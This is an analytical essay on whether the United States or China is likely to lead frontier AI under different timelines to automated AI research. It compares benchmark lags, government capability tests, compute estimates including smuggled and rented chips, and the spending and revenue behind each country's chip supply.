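# Which countries are likely to lead frontier AI under short and long timelines

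## What it means to lead in frontier AI, and what short and long timelines are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. At the end of 2026, American companies build these models and Chinese companies follow some months behind. A common view is that whether this order lasts depends on how quickly AI develops. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, from March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that American spending on data centres is widening the gap for now, but that China could outbuild everyone else if AI takes longer than expected. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, summed up the argument as "It's fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins."

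The guest only half agreed with the summary. He replied that he did not know what "fast timelines" meant, and that the US could win even on timelines that involve no AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most tasks). His complaint is fair, because nobody can test the line until both "timelines" and "wins" are defined. Under some definitions it is plainly true, and under others it means very little. The half about China has also lost at least one supporter. Dan Wang, who writes about the Chinese and American economies, explained in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that he used to think China was better placed in the long run, but has moved away from that view mainly because the gap in compute keeps growing. Compute is the processing power of AI chips available to train, test and run models, and Wang thinks Chinese chips need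 at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

### Four things "leading" can mean

In the simplest sense, leading in frontier AI means having the best model. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models across many tests, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Points are hard to interpret, so analysts often convert them into a lag, the number of months a second country takes to match the leading country's measured capability. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's lag at about six and a half months.

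A country can also lead by having the most compute. The American lead looks far larger by this measure, though estimates differ. The US has about 16 times China's computing power according to 80,000 Hours, and about seven times according to Wang. Even with the lower figure, a lag of half a year is surprising. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain it, because it gives a developer some of the benefit of the leader's compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers are widely believed to have gained a lot this way, and that several of them deny it.

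A country may also lead by using AI more widely than others in its firms, hospitals, factories and army. On this measure, the ranking of the US and China is disputed. Wang credits China with better-coordinated efforts to bring AI into its economy. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points to the American advantage in cloud computing, through which most firms get their AI, and adds that measures of digital capability rest on contradictory ideas of what diffusion is. The US is ahead in chatbot users. 80,000 Hours counts about 380 million monthly users for ByteDance's chatbot and more than twice that many weekly users for ChatGPT. However, most leading Chinese companies release their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. People in many countries, including the US, use these models, so use of Chinese AI has to be counted separately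 from use of AI in China.

Ukraine's rank depends on which of these meanings is used. It would be near the top in a ranking by military use but absent from a ranking by models. It has no frontier model and no large stock of chips, but CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* calls it the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI, with drones that steer themselves through Russian jamming and have raised the share of successful strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%.

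The remaining meaning of leading is being ahead when AI systems take over the work of AI research. Many forecasters care about that moment because AI systems could then improve their successors, which would improve theirs, and capability may rise very quickly. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. A country that enters one with a modest lead might come out with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one country or group to dominate all others. Today's ranking is good evidence of who will be ahead at that moment if it is near, but weak evidence if it is twenty years away.

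Dwarkesh Patel's line makes most sense with this last meaning, since the others give no obvious reason for a single date to settle anything. Some analysts think this is the wrong meaning to focus on. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the US would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and the race to AGI, but argues that China is mostly running other races. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* lists these as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further, saying that benchmark leads flip monthly and confer no durable advantage. That may be true between companies, but it does not fit the record between countries well. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese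 models behind American ones over the past year.

A better objection is that building AGI first may not amount to winning. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that the first country to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that it could fail to do so. If so, a country could be first to automate AI research and gain little from it. How much it gains depends largely on how fast capability rises afterwards, which nobody has observed yet. It seems best to forecast which country is ahead first, and to treat how much it gains from being ahead as a separate question.

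People go wrong here by changing what their terms mean partway through an argument. Qian describes a set of claims, common in Washington, that China's electricity, its researchers or the popularity of its open-weight models prove it is about to overtake the US at the frontier. She thinks most of these matter little to frontier progress, but she is considering a slowdown that would use up a lead of several months. Over twenty years, a country has much more time to turn a large supply of electricity or engineers into chips and models, so an input that she rightly sets aside for 2027 may belong in a forecast for 2045.

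### The three timelines

"Timeline" is as slippery a word as "lead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, observes that people who compare timelines are often talking about different milestones. The milestone that fits the question of leadership is full automation of AI research and development, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of producing better AI systems. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, builds three scenarios on it:

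- short timelines, with full automation by the end of 2027;
- medium timelines, by the end of 2035;
- long timelines, by the end of 2045.

Forethought clearly intends its three scenarios as alternatives, with automation arriving at roughly the stated dates, even though anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2045. In the short scenario, it expects an American company to reach automation first, very likely one of the current front-runners. In the medium scenario, the US is still the probable leader, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it becomes able to produce its whole chip supply chain domestically. In the long scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

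Forethought also expects the kind of intelligence explosion to depend on when it happens. An early one would be fast and driven mainly by better software. A later one would probably be slower and depend more on mass-producing chips, which China may do better than the US. A later date would therefore give China more time to catch up and also change what a country needs in order to lead. Leading in 2027 would depend on the models, researchers and chips a country already has or has ordered, while leading in 2045 would depend on factories that nobody has designed yet.

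The first date in Forethought's January 2026 note is, as of late November 2026, thirteen months away, and some forecasters now expect the milestone to be reached by then. Much of this shift stems from a report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published on 5 November after studying Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to AI itself, though human researchers still direct the work.

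If the leading country speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap between its models and those of the country behind. At the old pace, a country 6.5 months behind is missing 6.5 months' worth of progress. If the leader moves 1.9 times as fast, the same lag amounts to about 12 months of progress at the old pace (6.5 × 1.9). Chinese developers would have to speed up by the same factor just to keep the lag from growing. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies one company's rate to a whole country, but it shows how a lead of months could matter more as automation gets closer.

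Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and all of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That is close to full automation, though a company could pass it and still find some of its people useful. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only even odds of reaching it before 2029. So large a revision, based largely on one report about one company, could be reversed. Outsiders can check little of that report because Anthropic redacted a majority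 of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Mowshowitz's timeline is slightly longer. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The case for longer timelines comes from data on everyday work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs inside their own companies, where the tasks it can finish are far shorter than those in the well-known forecasts. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implies. Naam and METR can both be right, because METR's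 estimate concerns "well specified tasks", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, while Naam objects that real work is messy. If both are right, the timeline depends on how much of AI research is messy. Naam's evidence counts against 2027 but does little to distinguish 2035 from 2045.

The three dates are reference points, and their cutoffs are approximate. OpenAI, for instance, aims to have an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028. Full automation in that month would miss the "short" category by three months, but the balance between the US and China would be almost the same as in December 2027. For a date such as 2030, it makes sense to interpolate between the first two scenarios.

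### China and the "democracies"

Writers on this subject often compare China with a group of countries rather than with the US alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom Qian quotes, wants to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Others say "the West". This grouping makes sense because no single country makes an advanced AI chip on its own. American firms design most of them, but the factories, the memory and the machines that print the circuits come largely from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other parts of Europe. Dylan Patel adds Southeast Asia to the list. American export controls, which restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to another country, also work much better when these suppliers join in. It is reasonable to include the suppliers on the American side when comparing how many chips each side can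 produce.

For other purposes, calling the lead in models "democratic" obscures the fact that it belongs to a few companies in one country. No European company has a model near the top of the rankings, and European computing still depends on American cloud firms, as CEPA points out. The allies contribute things the leading American companies need to buy, and China would gain at least part of that advantage if the Dutch or the Koreans decided to sell to it freely. Chinese developers have also rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce has recently tightened its rules to stop this. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company trained one soon.

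The label also implies a judgement about which side ought to lead, which makes a forecast harder to check. Forethought states this judgement openly when it counts greater Chinese influence as a reason to expect worse outcomes from long timelines. "The United States" is the accurate name in a discussion of who has the best model, and "the United States and the allies that supply its chips and tools" is accurate in a discussion of production.

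### The order of a projection

Once these terms are defined, the first step is to measure the current lag between the best American and Chinese models. The second is to count each country's compute and estimate how many months of lead a given compute advantage provides. The third is to forecast chip production, researchers, electricity and deployment to 2045. The fourth is to assign a probability to each country being ahead in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and to revise it when a policy or an event changes one of the inputs. The last step is to estimate how much better or worse the long-run future would be under each leader, and to test that answer as rigorously as the forecast.

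## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

To measure China's lag, analysts take the best Chinese model's score on some scale and count how many months earlier an American model first reached it. Most recent estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

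Every model that has held the top ECI score since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

These figures stop in December 2025. In Epoch AI's newest related comparison, which covers January to May 2026, the leading open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. This is nearly a comparison of China and the United States, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American ones are closed. But it uses a more lenient test for catching up, so the drop from seven months to four doesn't mean that China gained three months.

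### When has a model caught up?

DeepSeek's R1, whose release on 20 January 2025 persuaded many people that China had drawn level, shows how much the counting rule matters. R1 scores 139.3 in a table of dated scores from Epoch AI. The American record at the time was 142.3, held by OpenAI's o1, and the record before that was 136.4, held by o1-mini. R1 falls between the two, so there are several defensible lags:

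- 34 days, counting from the release of o1, the first American model to pass R1's score;
- just over four months, counting from the release of o1-mini, the newest American record that R1 had itself beaten;
- a little under three months, if the American frontier rose in a straight line between those two releases.

Epoch's 14-month lag for GPT-4 can be reproduced only by counting from the release of the model that a Chinese model matched. Counted the same way, R1's lag is four months, which is the figure comparable to Epoch's average of seven.

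Epoch also repeats the calculation for every day and averages the results. The lag grows by a day each day between Chinese releases and drops when a better Chinese model appears. Most commentary is written on release day, when a new model's lag is at its smallest.

The scores are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6 in Epoch's earlier table and 146.5 in its 2026 table, while OpenAI's o3 moved only from 146.8 to 147.3. Epoch's US-China comparison treats scores within one point as equal, so V3.2 is behind o3 in the first table and level with it in the second, although neither model changed.

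### Turning points into months

In its early 2026 comparison, Epoch AI estimates the average gap between open and closed models as both 8 ECI points and four months. The American frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, 8 points should take 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12).

Most of the disagreement comes from Epoch's test for catching up. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older American record if the model comes out ahead in at least 5% of those resamples, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can pass. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the estimated lag grows from four months to six, close to the 6.4 months from simple division.

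The rest comes from uneven progress. Epoch describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an advance that took OpenAI eight and a half months. Dividing by an average rate hides this variation. For a forecast, six months is the better reading of these data, because a best estimate shouldn't resolve uncertainty in favor of the trailing side.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier score has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than before. At the older pace, a gap of 8 points would have meant a lag of about a year. Because the leader now gains the same number of points sooner, China's lag in months can shrink even if its models get no closer in points.

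### Why voters see almost no gap

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. This gap can be consistent with a lag of half a year because the two figures measure different things.

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the top model is rated about 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and a 40-point advantage means winning roughly 56% of the votes (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400))). The percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Epoch's 8-point gap would also sound small as a percentage, at about 5% of GPT-5.5's score.

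Voters also ask many questions that both models can answer well. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a similar problem with a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven American and Chinese models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The visible difference was the cost, which was $11.91 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A shop owner could reasonably conclude that China has caught up, but judging which country will automate AI research first requires tasks that the best models still fail.

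### What the government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses harder tasks. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model completes. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, CAISI (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 matched American models that were only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

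CAISI's scale uses the same unit as chess ratings, so its result can be compared with Arena's. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. On tasks that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, compared with 56% of votes on Arena, which shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tasks.

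The gap also varied widely across fields. On three mathematics tests, V4 equalled GPT-5.5 or came within three percentage points of it. In cybersecurity, V4 solved 32% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The lag looked shorter in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone, it matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. By August, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the next version was roughly at the frontier on benchmarks of agentic coding, meaning programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps on its own.

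Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, got the most attention of any Chinese model since R1. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that after one day of testing it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index and first on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models have made. A week later, the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved building attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 and K3 in none.

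The two institutes gave no lag in months for K3, but their figures imply a rough minimum. K3 scored 32% on the browser test, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% when CAISI tested it for the GLM-5.2 assessment. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 twelve weeks before K3 came out, so K3 was at least twelve weeks behind on this one test. A model can therefore be the world's best at making attractive web pages while still being months behind at breaking into computers. Difficult programming on unfamiliar tasks is probably the most relevant field for judging who will automate AI research, and PortBench is the closest of these tests to it.

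### Which way the errors run

Most of the known biases make the lag look shorter than it is. American companies often hold models back for safety or commercial reasons, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs sooner after training, so comparing released models sets China's newest work against older American work. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. On the day R1 came out, the best released American model scored 3 ECI points higher. Including o3, the American lead was more than 7 points, assuming the December version was as good as the one released in April.

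Outsiders can't measure the gap between unreleased American and Chinese models. That gap matters more for predicting which country will lead than the gap between released models, because a company can use a model for its own research before anyone else has access to it.

Developers can also train for well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. DeepSeek's own selection of tests gave a lag of two months, while CAISI, which committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, got eight. This is stronger evidence than the difference between public and private scores in CAISI's results. DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 34 on the private PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, a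 small American model, shows the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, against V4's 74% and 44%. PortBench may be harder and so spread all models further apart.

Other errors could make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and for its GLM-5.2 assessment it tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which gives them higher scores than ordinary users would see. That probably brings the result closer to what the companies have internally, but it overstates the lag between products. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and its table for early 2026 has no score for DeepSeek V4. This probably matters little, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 already scored slightly above GPT-5, which CAISI considers equal to V4.

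### Did the lag widen or narrow in 2025 and 2026?

Epoch's scores allow a rough reconstruction of the lag up to April 2026. The last column shows the lag in each case, counted from the day an American model first reached the Chinese model's score, which gives shorter lags than Epoch's rule. The final row uses Epoch's later table, in which some scores differ slightly.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best released American model | Gap in ECI points | Lag in months |
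|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (139.3) | o1 (142.3) | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking (145.3) | o3-pro (148.8) | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 31 December 2025 | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 | 5.2 |

The lag widened considerably in the second half of 2025. The best Chinese score barely moved between July and December, while the American record rose by more than five points. Chinese developers then made up some of the lag in time but little of the gap in points. Epoch AI's open-weight series also suggests a slight widening. Its average lag was three months and about 7 points in an earlier comparison that ran to October 2025, and four months and 8 points in early 2026.

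The case that the gap is narrowing rests mainly on evidence from the summer of 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that after K3 and a new model from Alibaba, the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post and discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record.

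These reports reflected a real improvement. GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag than DeepSeek V4 in CAISI's tests, and K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at hacking. But the percentages have the same weakness as Arena's, and "weeks" describes the gap only in the days right after a release. Headlines have changed direction with each new model. In the spring, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's eight-month figure as a sign that China was losing ground, although CAISI described a lead of roughly eight months as usual.

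By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points on Artificial Analysis' index. *GLM-5 Scales Up* puts the gap early in the year at only three points, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and GLM-5 at 50. The two gaps are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models lost some ground on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. It also credits American developers with a jump in capability, so part of the widening is probably real.

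Estimates in months were steadier. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model from September. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind in December, in line with the estimate from 80,000 Hours, with distillation and other ways of following the leader helping China stay that close. The nine months in Tom's Hardware's headline is a projection of how large the gap could become if American companies manage to block distillation.

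The lag was longer in December 2026 than in January 2025, but January 2025 is an unusually favourable starting point for China because R1 had just come out and o3 had not. The lag has hardly changed from Epoch's average of seven months for 2023 to 2025. It narrowed in early summer and widened in autumn, but neither trend lasted long enough to justify extending it to 2035. A projection that starts in December 2026 can reasonably use a lag of six to seven months for released models. It should allow more room for a longer lag than for a shorter one, because withheld models and training for public tests both hide part of the American lead.

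## Counting each country's computing power

How long China can stay only six to seven months behind depends partly on how much compute its developers have. Nobody publishes a complete count for either country, so analysts estimate it from chip sales. They multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's performance, add up the results and assign each chip to a country. They disagree mostly about the last step, because a chip designed in California may sit in a Malaysian data centre and be used by ByteDance.

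The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. A chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage for five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By spring 2026, Epoch's world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents.

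### A worked estimate for China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up four sources of Chinese compute.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
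| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most reliable figure, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. But counting chips without adjusting for performance is misleading. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls, and 116,000 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic performance. The H20s supplied 224,000 H100-equivalents of compute, less than twice the H800s' 116,000, although there were about 13 times as many of them.

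The smuggling figure is much less reliable. For 2025 it comes from a simulation that picks each unknown at random from a plausible range, repeats this 200,000 times and takes the median result. That median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

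A second ChinaTalk author, who hadn't seen this result, also arrived at 2.8 million in a companion piece based on demand. The author estimates that the work Chinese AI services do requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are running at any moment, which gives 2.8 million (558,000 ÷ 0.20). But the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The match between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

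### Why the published ratios differ

China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are about 14% of the world total, but only about 1.8 million of them, or 9% of the world total, are in China. The rest are rented abroad. Epoch gets a similar result from customs records and data on Chinese production. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

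Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, gives no source or definition for his figure of "roughly seven times", but it is probably a count of this kind. If so, it leaves out the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. It probably includes some smuggled chips, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. It would miss chips declared in neither country.

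The ratio of 16 to 1 comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. 80,000 Hours presents it as a comparison of the two countries' computing power, but Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, describes it as an advantage in training compute. On that reading, the ratio compares the computing power that leading laboratories have for training, and excludes the many chips in both countries used to run chatbots or recommend videos. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Heffernan says whether the Chinese figure includes rented or smuggled chips.

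Counting chips by owner gives a ratio almost as high. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71%, or roughly 14 times as much. The highest ratio in circulation comes from 80,000 Hours, which reports that the US produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. This must refer to chips that American companies design, since factories in Taiwan make most of them.

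| What the ratio compares | US to China | Chips rented abroad | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the US against all compute China can use | 5 to 1 | Included | Included |
| Compute located in each country | 7 to 1 | Excluded | Partly included |
| Compute that companies own | 14 to 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training compute | 16 to 1 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Compute from each country's own chips | 50 to 1 | Excluded | Excluded |

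The first row divides Epoch's 72% by ChinaTalk's 14%. This slightly understates the US advantage, because American companies also use data centres abroad. Even if they used every chip in the world that China doesn't, the ratio would only be about 6 to 1.

An older 5 to 1 ratio, which has a different origin, is also still cited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the US had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) repeated those shares in February. That count depends on finding individual data centres, which is difficult in China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such figures for China are lower bounds. Counting chips sold avoids much of this problem.

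The American share has also risen since then. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, reports that the US received 60% to 63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The world's stock of chips is growing so quickly that recent purchases soon outweigh older ones. A ratio based on all chips sold since 2022 therefore understates the current American advantage.

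The 16 to 1 ratio is probably more useful than the national ratio of 7 to 1 for forecasting who will automate AI research, because that work happens in a few leading laboratories. The national ratio is better for judging how widely a country could use AI and how much compute its government could redirect to its best developers in an emergency. China could narrow the gap between laboratories considerably by concentrating its chips in one or two companies, but it would have to take those chips from businesses that currently earn money with them.

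All these ratios use peak operations per second, which is a poor guide to how well chips run finished models, because that also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, yet according to ChinaTalk it may be better than the H100 at serving users. Measuring the H20 by operations per second therefore makes China look weaker than it is. But the measure also understates newer chips, most of which go to American companies, and this makes China look stronger. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for operations per second. Huawei's chips may also fall short of their rated speed in practice.

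### Chips that China rents

80,000 Hours calls renting the biggest channel through which China gets American compute. The April estimate put rented compute at more than a third of all Chinese compute. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. Because the method changed, the lower figure doesn't show that renting declined. Data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

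Rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because they are newer and are in larger clusters than most chips in China. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could do much large-scale training on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Its November view is more convincing. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled. Companies can also avoid the delay in sending data by carrying it on a plane. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew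 to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

This supply is concentrated and easy to disrupt. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. Later that month, the US issued a rule restricting such rentals. If the rule works, the values in the first row of the table above would move towards those in the second.

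### What pays for the chips

Goldman Sachs projected that the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investments, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to Heffernan. That 7.5 to 1 ratio is close to the ratio of chips in the two countries. But some estimates show Chinese spending growing slightly faster than American spending, by over 80% a year against 76%, while the American share of new compute keeps rising. Chinese companies can't buy the chips they would choose, so they probably get less compute for each extra dollar.

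The gap in revenue is wider. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of only about $300 million in June, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV cites.

Dylan Patel argues that this difference reinforces itself. In March, he pointed out that Anthropic had added $6 billion of annual revenue in a month. Ten months at that rate would add $60 billion, and serving that extra business would require about $40 billion of compute a year. Renting a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs roughly $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need four more gigawatts, not counting any for research.

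In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel says that a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Anthropic can spend the surplus on training a better model, which earns more per megawatt and lets the company outbid other buyers for the next batch of chips. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027.

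Chinese developers have trouble entering this loop. Patel thinks the leading Chinese laboratories other than ByteDance have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than five gigawatts by the end of the year. Even 100 megawatts would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year at his prices, several times Moonshot's revenue. A shortage of chips also limits how much Moonshot can earn. According to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity after releasing K3 and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added more.

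The loop depends on high returns. Without them, Patel says, American companies would have built enormous capacity that doesn't pay for itself, while China would have used the time to build its own complete chip supply chain. Safety concerns could also keep returns low. If American companies aren't allowed to release their best models, their revenue per megawatt stops growing and they can't outbid everyone else.

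So far the evidence for the loop comes largely from Anthropic, which only began making a profit in the second quarter of 2026. The rising American share of new compute fits Patel's argument, but export controls would produce the same pattern even if AI earned very little. Companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use in 2027, so the argument is more persuasive for that year than for 2035.

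Patel's later estimate of China's share is close to Epoch's, although he measures electrical power rather than operations. He says about 70% of new AI capacity now goes to the US and less than 10% to China. In 2022, the US was adding 45% to 50% and China 30% to 35%. He expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, out of more than 200 worldwide, and to get less computing from each gigawatt because its chips will be worse.

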